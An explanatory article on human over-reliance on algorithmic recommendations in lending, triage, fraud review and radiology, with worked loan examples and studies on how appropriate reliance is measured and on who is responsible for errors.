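# Over-reliance on algorithmic recommendations in credit, triage and fraud decisions, and who is responsible for them

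## How an algorithm's recommendation becomes a decision about a person

When lenders, hospitals and bank fraud departments make decisions about individual people, software now often processes the case before any employee does. The software, which may use a fixed rule, a statistical model or a language model, produces an algorithmic recommendation: a score, a ranking, a flag or a proposed decision. A human reviewer, such as a loan officer, a triage nurse or a fraud analyst, then accepts or rejects it.

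Reviewers can over-rely on an algorithm by following a wrong recommendation, or under-rely on it by dismissing a right one. Any such process therefore raises the questions of whether the reviewer is really deciding and who is responsible if the decision is wrong. Both are hard to discuss in the abstract, because several people and organisations have usually acted on a case before the reviewer opens it.

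### One loan application, from data to appeal

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a €10,000 loan. The bank uses the information on her form and buys her repayment history from a credit bureau, a company that collects debt records from many lenders. The applicant and the bureau are the data suppliers. If the bureau still lists a debt that she paid off last year, the mistake carries through every later step. Data quality is a known weak point. In 2025, the European Central Bank's supervisors held workshops with 13 banks that use AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. Only a few of those banks reported that they effectively apply data management standards and adapt them to AI models, according to *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025).

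The data go into a model. Its developer has fitted it to past loans, looking for the combination of facts that best separates borrowers who repaid from borrowers who did not. For a new applicant the model returns a score, in this case an estimated 12% chance of default. The developer controls which past loans go into the fitting, which facts the model may use and what counts as a default. The organisation that puts the model to work is the deployer, and developer and deployer are often the same. Most of the 13 banks built their credit and fraud models in-house, as the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) records, though cloud companies often host them, and no bank lets a model go on learning after deployment. (The banks supplied this information themselves, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from so small a sample.)

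A 12% chance of default is not yet a decision. Somebody at the bank has to fix the threshold, the score at which the bank treats an application differently. In its simplest form the reasoning is a short calculation. Let the bank gain G on a loan that the borrower repays and lose L on one that defaults. At default probability p, the loan is worth on average

(1 − p)G − pL,

which is positive as long as p is below G / (G + L). With a gain of €900 and a loss of €8,100, break-even lies at 10%, and the applicant is over the line. If the bank raises its interest rate so that the gain becomes €1,500, break-even moves to about 15.6% and she is comfortably under it (assuming the higher rate does not itself make default likelier). Nothing about her has changed. A manager controls this number, and in practice will also weigh how much risk the bank wants to carry and how many files its staff can read.

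The score and threshold together produce the recommendation, "refuse", which appears on the loan officer's screen. The officer may know something the model does not consider, such as that the applicant started a better-paid job last week. Approving the loan despite the recommendation is called an override. The officer formally has full control over this step, but in practice that control depends on the time allowed per file, the evidence on the screen, and what happens to officers who override often, all of which other people set.

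The bank then notifies the applicant, and it decides how much the notice tells her that she could use to contest the refusal. Her last step is an appeal. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* explains this as processing without human intervention that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Where the law permits such a decision, the safeguards may include a right to human intervention. For some applicants, then, the appeal is the first time a person reads the file. If someone has already read it, a second reader who starts from the same score and the same "refuse" may not add much.

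### The same chain in triage and in fraud review

Triage means sorting patients by urgency. The steps from recommendation to decision take seconds to minutes, and waiting can harm the patient, so a nurse cannot leave a doubtful case until tomorrow as a loan officer can. There may also be more than one reviewer. In England's NHS 111 telephone service, from which Sexton analysed 98,946 calls, a non-clinician using decision software assesses the caller first, and a clinician, also using software, reassesses about half of patients.

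In fraud review, software scores payments in real time and sends alerts to investigators, who work through long queues in which real fraud is rare. False alarms are a persistent problem. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause of disuse, their word for neglecting an automated aid. They traced many false alarms to designers who set the alarm without considering how rare the event is.

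### How much of the choice reaches the reviewer

Organisations can divide the work between software and staff in different ways. Under full automation, the output takes effect without review, which is how some of the ECB's banks handle small retail loans. Under a confirmation rule, nothing happens until a person accepts or rejects the recommendation. A ranking determines which cases a person sees. Suppose a fraud system ranks 5,000 payments by suspicion and the analysts have time for the top 200. They may be free to decide those 200 however they like, but the other 4,800 go through because of their rank, without an analyst judging them.

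*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* treats the choice of a level of automation as a social and ethical matter as well as a technical one. It acknowledges that full automation is often the best solution for rigid tasks in which the system is unlikely to fail. Deciding on small loans might be such a task, depending on how often the credit bureau's records are wrong.

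Real processes mix these arrangements, which makes it hard to tell which step is the decision. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, examined processes with several stages, some manual and some automated, and found the GDPR's rule on automated decisions difficult to apply to them. A bank might automatically refuse every applicant above a 30% default risk and send the rest to loan officers. Human involvement then looks adequate across all applicants, even though those refused automatically get none. Automation at an early stage can also rule out a result regardless of what the person at the final stage does. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for the legal journal Jotwell, gave the example of a risk score that a credit agency computes and another firm acts on. She pointed to a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, about the German agency Schufa,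 on whether the score is itself the automated decision.

The phrase "human in the loop" does not help much in explaining how a recommendation becomes a decision. The ECB found that the banks interpreted it differently, and at some it meant only that an employee would explain the credit decision to a customer who asked.

### Five terms for what goes wrong

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
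| Over-reliance | Following a recommendation when it is wrong | A loan officer turns down a reliable borrower because the screen shows "refuse" |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting or ignoring a recommendation when it is right | A fraud analyst closes a correct alert unread after a morning of false ones |
| Automation bias | The tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own search for and weighing of information | A triage nurse sees "non-urgent" and stops asking questions |
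| Commission error | Doing the wrong thing because the system recommended it | A nurse sends a patient with a heart attack to the waiting room on the software's advice |
| Omission error | Missing a problem because the system did not flag it | An analyst passes over an obvious theft that carries no alert |

Over-reliance and under-reliance describe what happened in a case, and someone has to know the right answer before applying either word. Automation bias is a proposed explanation for over-reliance. Writers often treat the two as the same thing; Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, define the bias as the tendency to over-rely on automation. Alberdi (2009) objected that even the term "over-reliance" suggests a mistaken picture of the causes. If a manager believes that staff rely on the computer too much, the obvious remedies are training and new procedures, but these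 do not address every mechanism that can make a person miss what an alerting system missed. The objection seems right to me when applied to diagnoses such as "people trust computers", and it is a reason to use "over-reliance" only for the result.

*Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient-safety magazine PSQH, describes a hospital incident that shows people can over-rely on a machine even when they notice conflicting information. A nurse fetching a drug from an automated dispensing cabinet noticed that the cabinet's display did not match the patient's medication record, but assumed the display was correct. The patient should have received 300 mg of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, but received 300 mg of long-acting diltiazem, a heart drug. By the next morning, when staff caught the error, the patient had low blood pressure and a slow pulse.

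### From the cockpit to the clinic

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. Airlines had automated much of the cockpit to reduce human error, but psychologists working with NASA suspected that the aids were also causing a new kind of error. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment, and *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes it at greater length.

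In a simulated flight task, eighty students kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges were always accurate.

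Of the six events without a prompt, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for students who had never had an aid. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though they knew that the gauges contradicting them were correct. Nearly a quarter followed all six. Overestimating the aid's reliability does not explain this, because on average they put it at about 81% when it was 94%.

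In the 1999 experiment, students with the aid got 88.67 of the 100 events right, and students without it got 83.68. The abstract could easily mislead readers on this, because it reports that people without the aid outperformed people with it. By a rough calculation from the figures in Skitka's report, aided students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If behaviour stayed the same, the aid would stop improving overall results once it failed on roughly one event in five. That assumption may well not hold, and these were students with a joystick and no passengers, so the exact figure should not be applied to a bank or a hospital. Any assessment there should still count both the errors an aid prevents and the errors it causes.

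Attention is a large part of the later explanation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) brought together automation bias and automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that usually works. Until then, researchers had mostly treated the two separately. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes the literature as still divided on whether bias and complacency are two phenomena or one.

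Medicine took up the concept through clinical decision support, software that advises doctors on diagnosis or prescribing. Goddard and colleagues complained in a review that research on such systems mostly shows better overall performance and often overlooks the new errors that come with it. Goddard then measured both effects in her doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012). Twenty-six general practitioners each wrote prescriptions for 20 simulated patients, first alone and then with advice that was correct 70% of the time. Accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. The doctors changed a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 5.2%, or about 27 of 520. The 5.2% figure probably understates the influence of bad advice, since doctors could make that change only when their first prescription was right.

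There is less evidence on language models, the newest kind of aid. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes it as plausible that fluent, confident prose makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed the bias by following a language model's wrong diagnostic advice. That result does not show whether physicians follow such advice more readily than they would a bare score.

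### Deciding and answering for the decision

Suppose the bank refused the woman wrongly, because of the paid-off debt in the bureau's records. The file carries the loan officer's name, but the bureau supplied the error, the developer chose to weight old debts heavily, a manager set the cut-off at 10%, and the officer had four minutes and a screen showing "refuse". In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), company co-founder Tony Bader argues that a signature identifies who was accountable but not who shaped the decision. His piece is opinion and offers no measurements, but the distinction holds. The person who formally makes a decision may have had very little influence on the result.

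Over-reliance and responsibility need to be considered together. Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022) note in *Overreliance on AI* that calls for human oversight make users the last line of defence against a system's failures. It is fair to expect this of an officer who has the time, evidence and authority to disagree, but much less fair if the officer has none of them. Theories of responsibility differ on how far blame should then move to the manager or the developer.

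Answerability may also affect the quality of the review. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put professional pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would be held to account made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord, by their own report, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. However, this comes from an analysis after the fact, and careful people may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. When pilots described how they had decided, they also tended to remember seeing confirming signals that had never been there, so a reviewer's memory of what they looked at may be unreliable evidence when a bad decision is investigated.

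## Measuring whether reviewers rely on recommendations too much

Reviewers can misremember how they reached a decision, so an organisation that wants to know whether its staff over-rely on an algorithm has to study the decisions themselves. The easiest measure to obtain is usually the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the recommendation, or its complement, the override rate. Neither rate is enough to tell over-reliance from careful review. A loan officer who agrees with the software in 89% of cases may be accepting whatever the screen shows, or she may be reading every file carefully and reaching the same conclusion as a good model, as one would hope if both are competent.

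Questionnaires about trust are not enough to measure over-reliance, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option. Researchers have therefore moved towards measuring "appropriate reliance", which roughly means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, but they do not yet agree on how to do so. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 experiments with objective measures of it and sorted them into three rival views. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so there is much less evidence about professionals.

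Definitions of over-reliance differ. If a person starts with a wrong answer, receives correct advice and switches, one view classes this as appropriate reliance and another as "beneficial over-reliance", according to a comparison in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024).

### Recording a judgement before the advice

Schemmer and colleagues have the person decide twice. She judges the case alone, sees the recommendation, and then gives a final decision. They set aside the cases in which her first judgement already matched the advice, because there nobody can tell whether she relied on the algorithm or on herself. From the remaining cases they calculate two shares:

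- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases in which she was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which she switched to the right answer. A low value indicates under-reliance.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases in which she was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer. A low value indicates over-reliance.

Suppose a bank takes 200 old loans whose outcomes it knows and asks a loan officer to judge whether each borrower repaid. The algorithm is right in 160 cases, and the officer, working alone, is right in 150.

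| Before the officer sees the advice | Cases | What she then does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 124 | Keeps her answer | 124 |
| Only the algorithm is right | 36 | Adopts the advice in 27 | 27 |
| Only the officer is right | 26 | Resists the advice in 13 | 13 |
| Neither is right | 14 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Total | 200 | | 164 |

Her relative AI reliance is 27 out of 36, or 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 13 out of 26, or 50%. She gets 82% of her final answers right, compared with 80% for the algorithm and 75% for her first judgements. If she had picked the right side in every disagreement, she would have got 186 out of 200 right, or 93%.

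She departs from the recommendation 22 times, 9 times when it was right and 13 times when it was wrong, which makes an override rate of 11%. Her final accuracy would have been 69% if all 22 overrides had rejected right advice, and 91% if they had all rejected wrong advice. The override rate is 11% in all three scenarios, so a manager who saw only that rate could not tell them apart.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* describes the traditional view as counting every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. This count misleads in a different way. The algorithm was wrong 40 times, and the officer's final answer matched it in 27 of those cases, so she would be said to have over-relied about two-thirds of the time. But in 14 of the 27, she had made the same mistake before she saw any advice. The advice changed her answer from right to wrong in the other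 13. Schemmer and colleagues think this distinction also matters ethically, because an officer misled by the system is in a different position from one who would have made the mistake without it.

Merging the two shares into one score is also risky. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to the advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. A vendor could cite the overall score as proof that explanations improve oversight, even though participants caught no more of the system's errors with them.

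A practical difficulty is that relative self-reliance usually rests on few cases. With 13 out of 26, the officer's true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 32% and 68%. A better algorithm makes the problem worse, because it supplies fewer errors to resist. When Schemmer and colleagues tested 199 people on spotting fake hotel reviews, they chose the 16 reviews so that the model was wrong about half of them, although its general accuracy was 86%. This gives enough errors to count, but people may treat such a poor adviser differently from the one they would meet at work. (A deployer can also place a few seeded errors, recommendations it knows to be wrong, among live cases.)

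### What counts as a successful review

Neither share has a set threshold for acceptable reliance. A deployer could require the reviewer and algorithm together to perform better than the algorithm alone, or only to do no worse than the reviewer alone. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) states both criteria. Schemmer and colleagues are stricter and call reliance appropriate only when the pair performs better than either the person or the algorithm alone.

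The loan officer nominally meets all of these standards, with 82% against 80% and 75%, but her lead over the algorithm is small. It comes from 13 overrides that helped and 9 that hurt, and a fair coin tossed 22 times splits at least that unevenly about half the time. The bank would need many more than 200 cases to know whether she improves on the algorithm's accuracy.

The general practitioners in Goddard's prescribing study met the lower standard, because they gained from the advice, but not the higher one, because they would have done better by accepting all of it.

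The right standard depends on what the review is for. If the organisation could lawfully and safely run the algorithm without a reviewer, then keeping one who makes the results less accurate needs some other justification. This might be an applicant's claim to have a person consider her case, or protection against a rare breakdown that barely affects average accuracy. If the algorithm could never run alone, the organisation should compare reviewers who use it with reviewers who don't, and drop the tool if it makes them perform worse.

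Accuracy is also a crude measure because every mistake counts equally. In the earlier loan example, a default costs the bank €8,100 and a wrongly refused borrower costs it €900 in lost profit. An officer who corrects eight wrongful refusals but approves one extra loan that defaults has improved her accuracy and lost the bank €900.

### Following too often, or following in the wrong cases

Under the usual definitions, a result like the prescribing one can look like both under-reliance and over-reliance. When a person working with an algorithm does better than the person alone but worse than the algorithm alone, the person seems to under-rely, since following the advice more often would have raised the score. Yet researchers who examine the individual mistakes in such experiments often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which they call over-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic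 Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the definition confuses how often a person follows the algorithm with how well she chooses when to follow it.

They begin with the reliance level, the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the algorithm. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the same quantity the switch fraction. The loan officer followed the advice in 27 + 13 = 40 of her 62 disagreements, or 65%. Guo and colleagues then compare her actual score, B, with three others:

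- **The baseline, R₀**, is what she would get by always following whichever of the two is better on average. Here that is the algorithm, with 160 right.
- **The benchmark, R**, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the information available to choose between the two answers in each case. If that information always identifies the right answer, R is 186.
- **The constrained benchmark, Rᵐ**, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the algorithm exactly as often as the officer does. With 40 disagreements to concede, this person would accept the 36 right recommendations and 4 wrong ones, and finish with 182.

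The gap between R and R₀, 26 cases, is the most that combining the two could add. Guo and colleagues express both losses as fractions of it:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀) = (186 − 182) / 26 ≈ 15%

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀) = (182 − 164) / 26 ≈ 69%

The officer falls 22 cases short of the ideal, 4 because she follows the algorithm too often and 18 because she follows it in the wrong cases. A memo telling staff to be more sceptical would therefore address only the smaller part of the problem. She needs help deciding when to overrule the algorithm, such as information about the kinds of applicant it assesses badly.

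The figure of 186 depends on hindsight. Suppose nothing in the files distinguished the 36 cases where the algorithm was right from the 26 where the officer was. The best policy would then be to follow the algorithm in all 62, and an officer who followed it in 40 would be under-relying heavily. The same behaviour counts as slight over-reliance only if she could have used the evidence she had to tell the two kinds of case apart. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate the benchmark in two ways. The upper estimate assumes that the right answer in each case was knowable, as the figures above do. The lower one comes from grouping similar cases and finding which adviser did better in each group.

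The same problem affects the two shares. A relative self-reliance of 50% looks poor, but if a reviewer can't detect any pattern in the algorithm's errors, training cannot raise it without also making her reject good advice.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, people answered questions from the American law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected that the AI's explanations failed to help because they led people to rely on it too much. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their judgements. A deployer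 would do well to check for this before blaming its reviewers, because in such a setting they could hardly improve on the algorithm.

The framework covers only choices between two answers, so it does not fit an officer who responds to "refuse" by offering half the loan. Guo and colleagues also concede that an intervention aimed at one of the losses will probably affect the other.

### What reviewers would have done without the advice

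The measures so far depend on a judgement recorded before the advice appears. Many workplaces have no such record, because the recommendation is already on the screen when the reviewer opens the case. Asking for a first judgement also changes how people use the advice. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, people who judged first relied on the algorithm at closer to the ideal rate than people who saw its advice at once. A test that asks for a first judgement may therefore make reliance look closer to ideal than it is in everyday work where reviewers aren't asked for one.

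The alternative is to compare reviewers who see the advice with reviewers who do not. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) did this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, in which 13 Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. The researchers randomized access to an AI assistant that listened in and displayed possible diagnoses. In the unassisted consultations, the assistant still ran but its suggestions were hidden, so the researchers could count how often physicians matched a wrong suggestion they had never seen.

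When the assistant was wrong and its suggestion was visible, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the wrong suggestion was hidden, the first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 consultations (40%), probably because a misleading case misleads people and software in the same direction. The 57% therefore cannot be attributed entirely to over-reliance. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, seeing the suggestion raised the match rate by 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +36.8). This difference was not statistically significant, and the trial is compatible with anything from no over-reliance to a great deal of it.

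The 51 visible errors and the 47 hidden ones may also differ slightly in kind, which would make the comparison less exact. The assistant based its suggestions on the live conversation, and seeing them may have changed the questions physicians asked.

In the same trial, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in an adjusted 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. That benefit may well be smaller in practice, because Cusacovich and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases and barred physicians in both groups from looking anything up elsewhere, which doctors can normally do. One of the listed affiliations is Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

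### Whether a different score would change the decision

Even a comparison group does not help to identify errors where no answer key exists. Admissions officers at a selective university are putting together a class with several aims in mind, and no later event proves that they should have taken a particular applicant. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, therefore asked whether the decision about the same applicant would change if the screen showed a different score. They call this algorithmic sensitivity:

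sensitivity = P(admitted, if the higher score is shown) − P(admitted, if the lower score is shown)

The researchers built two models of similar accuracy by training them on slightly different years of past applications, because deliberately giving some applicants a worse score than they deserved would have been unethical. Each model scored applicants from 1 to 10. The models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 people who applied in the 2022 cycle. For each applicant, the officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random.

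Among the applicants on whom the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% of those shown with the higher score and 4.0% of those shown with the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant, and the data rule out an effect much larger than one point. But a one-point effect would raise an applicant's chance of admission by a quarter, from 4% to 5%, so the experiment does not rule out an effect that would matter to applicants. In 45% of the disagreements, the two scores were only one step apart. Larger gaps between the scores did not produce a consistently larger effect, although few applicants had very large gaps.

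Low sensitivity does not prove good judgement. As Lee and colleagues point out, the officers may have ignored the score, or they may have given it weight while sensibly discounting small differences. If the score was useful and they ignored it, they relied on it too little. The university also presented the score as a rough guide to where officers should direct their attention, with no threshold. The result may not apply to a loan officer who sees the word "refuse", because she is under more pressure.

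### When the bank never learns the right answer

The worked example depended on using old loans that the bank had granted, because the bank knew who had repaid them. In ordinary business, it learns the outcomes only of loans it grants. If an officer overrides a "refuse" recommendation and the borrower defaults, the mistake shows up in the accounts. If she accepts the recommendation and turns away someone who would have repaid, the bank has no record of the error. The bank's records therefore make overriding recommendations look riskier than following them.

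Suppose the system recommends refusing 200 loan applicants. The officer approves 20 of them anyway, of whom 18 repay, and refuses the other 180. We can't infer that 90% of the 180 would also have repaid, because she presumably picked the 20 most promising. Without more information, the number who would have repaid could be anywhere from 0 to 180, and an honest report would give that range.

A bank can narrow that range in a few ways. It can test officers on old loans with known outcomes, as in the example, though those borrowers had already passed an earlier screening and may be easier to judge than the people it now refuses. It can copy the admissions experiment and show officers scores from two equally accurate models, which shows whether the score influences their decisions but not whether it should. It can also have a panel of experienced lenders reread a sample of refusals without seeing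 the score, but their verdict is only an expert opinion, and they may miss the same things the officer missed.

The most informative method is to grant a small random sample of the loans that officers have decided to refuse and see how many default. On the earlier figures, an applicant with a 12% chance of default loses the bank €180 on average (0.88 × €900 − 0.12 × €8,100), so 100 such loans would cost about €18,000. The bank should compare the sample's default rate with its break-even rate of 10%. It should not count each repaid loan as a wrongful refusal, because at a 12% risk 88 of the 100 borrowers would be expected to repay even though refusing them all was the profitable policy. If only 5 of the 100 default, the recommendations are probably too strict, and officers have probably been wrong to follow them.

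Random approval will leave some borrowers with debts they cannot repay. The bank can limit this harm by sampling only applicants just over the threshold, though it then learns nothing about the rest. In triage, randomly withholding urgent care from patients the software has flagged is much harder to defend. It is more acceptable to give a random sample of "non-urgent" patients a full examination and count how many needed urgent care.

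## Why people follow wrong recommendations, and when they ignore right ones

The measures above can show that a loan officer follows the algorithm in the wrong cases, but not why. An officer who never opened the file has a different problem from one who read it, disagreed, and assumed the software was more likely to be right. Another may have accepted the recommendation only because overriding it means writing a memo to her supervisor.

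### Wrong suggestions in mammography

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured how far wrong advice can mislead professionals. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each image and believed it came from a new AI product, which the researchers were simulating. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

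| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, so hospitals cannot use these figures to estimate how many mistakes to expect. If inexperienced readers kept the same two success rates but the software erred in only 5% of cases, they would rate about 77% of mammograms correctly, compared with about 62% in the experiment.

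Readers might not keep the same rates, though. Those who see many errors may become suspicious, in which case more reliable software would mislead them more strongly each time it failed. The experiment could therefore overstate the total harm while understating the effect of a single rare error.

The study also had no readings without a suggestion, so the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If inexperienced readers would have scored below 62% on their own, the suggestions helped them overall, even with this many of them wrong.

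*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a later experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. These differences by experience resemble the mammography result, but 30 readings per group are too few to show that experts are unaffected by false AI marks.

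Training in AI does not guarantee that people will avoid following wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Some received a language model's ordinary suggestions, and others received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases. Those who received the planted errors reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the effect.

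### Saved effort and divided attention

One explanation for such results is that reviewers stop looking once they have a recommendation. Researchers tested this with ten breast-screening readers from England's NHS, tracking their eyes as they read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cases unaided. They also looked less often and for less time, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

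This is an omission error. The eye movements are stronger evidence than a questionnaire could be that readers were saving effort, but they aren't conclusive, because a reader who sincerely concludes that a scan is clear will also stop looking at it. The test set contained many more AI errors than ordinary screening would, but ordinary screening adds interruptions and competing tasks, which encourage complacency.

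### Anchoring on the number shown

Anchoring means staying close to the first number one sees, even with good reason to move away from it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, published in PNAS Nexus. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list stated which of the student's five answers were correct, so anyone could work out the fair mark, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. They told some teachers that the 5 came from a colleague and others that it came from an algorithm.

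When the suggested mark of 5 came from a colleague, the teachers' own marks were still off from the fair mark by an average of 1.4 points in the harsh version and 1.9 points in the lenient one. The suggestion was 3 points off, so many teachers corrected it only partly. Evidently, a suggested mark can influence people even when it doesn't come from a machine.

Some of the remaining gap may reflect the teachers' own marking policies. Several wrote that they allow for illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances. The experiment did not include a group that saw no suggested mark, so it could not show how much of the gap was anchoring.

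### Trust after a run of good advice

Dratsch and colleagues showed participants ten correct suggestions first, to make their imaginary product credible. No group saw errors from the start, so it is unknown how much those ten cases affected the results.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, tracked how clinicians' trust changed from case to case. Each of the 59 nurses and 9 physicians saw 21 fictional patients, with a language model's diagnosis and advice for each patient. The first four recommendations were right and the next two were wrong. Overall, only 10 of the 21 were right. After each case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct and gained or lost points.

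Participants' trust fell surprisingly little, by 0.027 points per case on a seven-point scale, or about half a point over the series. When the researchers analysed the two sets of cases separately, trust fell in only one. Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16%). These figures include 50 missing decisions, which the researchers counted as rejections. Trust in one recommendation also predicted trust in the next, which would fit the idea that early success carries over.

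The participants rated wrong recommendations as less trustworthy than right ones, by about 0.8 points. They often had some doubts about the advice but accepted it anyway. However, the percentages may not hold for doctors working in their own specialty, because the participants came from a paid online panel, nobody checked their licences, and most were nurses judging diagnoses.

### Doubt about one's own skill

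Inexperienced readers deferred most in both the mammography and the aneurysm experiments. They may have doubted their own judgement or been less able to see that the advice was wrong. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* provides more direct evidence, because radiology residents in the study gave reasons for revising their assessments after seeing the AI's output. When they changed a rating, they cited trusting the AI over their first judgement about as often as they cited an overlooked finding that the AI had pointed out. When they changed only their stated confidence, they mainly cited trust in the AI.

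Self-doubt does not explain every case. In the marking experiment, the AI label increased deference to harsh marks most clearly among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The differences from other teachers are statistically uncertain, but the results give managers no reason to assume that staff who are comfortable with software will be best at questioning its recommendations.

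### Workload

Hurried reviewers seem likely to check less, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites earlier studies in which complex tasks and time pressure appeared to increase over-reliance. The effect of time pressure is hard to isolate. Choudhury and colleagues gave one group 45 seconds per case and the other no limit, but the two groups also saw different patients, so the comparison is weak evidence of the effect of time pressure.

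Workload could also increase under-reliance. A reviewer with no time to investigate can quickly accept or dismiss a recommendation. Her choice probably depends on the system's reputation, which frequent false alarms can ruin.

### Rewards for agreeing

An organisation can encourage reviewers to agree with recommendations without setting an explicit target for agreement. It may require a written reason for every override, or investigate a bad outcome only when the reviewer departed from the recommendation. The closest evidence on such incentives comes from bail courts in Kentucky, where judges decide whether defendants must put up money to leave jail before trial.

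Kentucky's judges already had a risk score that classed each defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation against money bail for the low and moderate groups. Albright (2025) argues in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that this change makes it possible to separate two theories of how algorithms influence judges. If algorithms influence judges only by informing them, adding a recommendation based on a score they already have should change nothing. If a recommendation also protects judges from blame when a released defendant commits a crime, they should become more lenient.

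Albright compared how decisions changed after the law in low- and moderate-risk cases with how they changed in high-risk cases, which received no new recommendation. Lenient decisions in the low and moderate groups rose by about 50%. The law also required judges to consider the score, which some had been ignoring, and this caused part of the rise. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the score in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for this, she estimated that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

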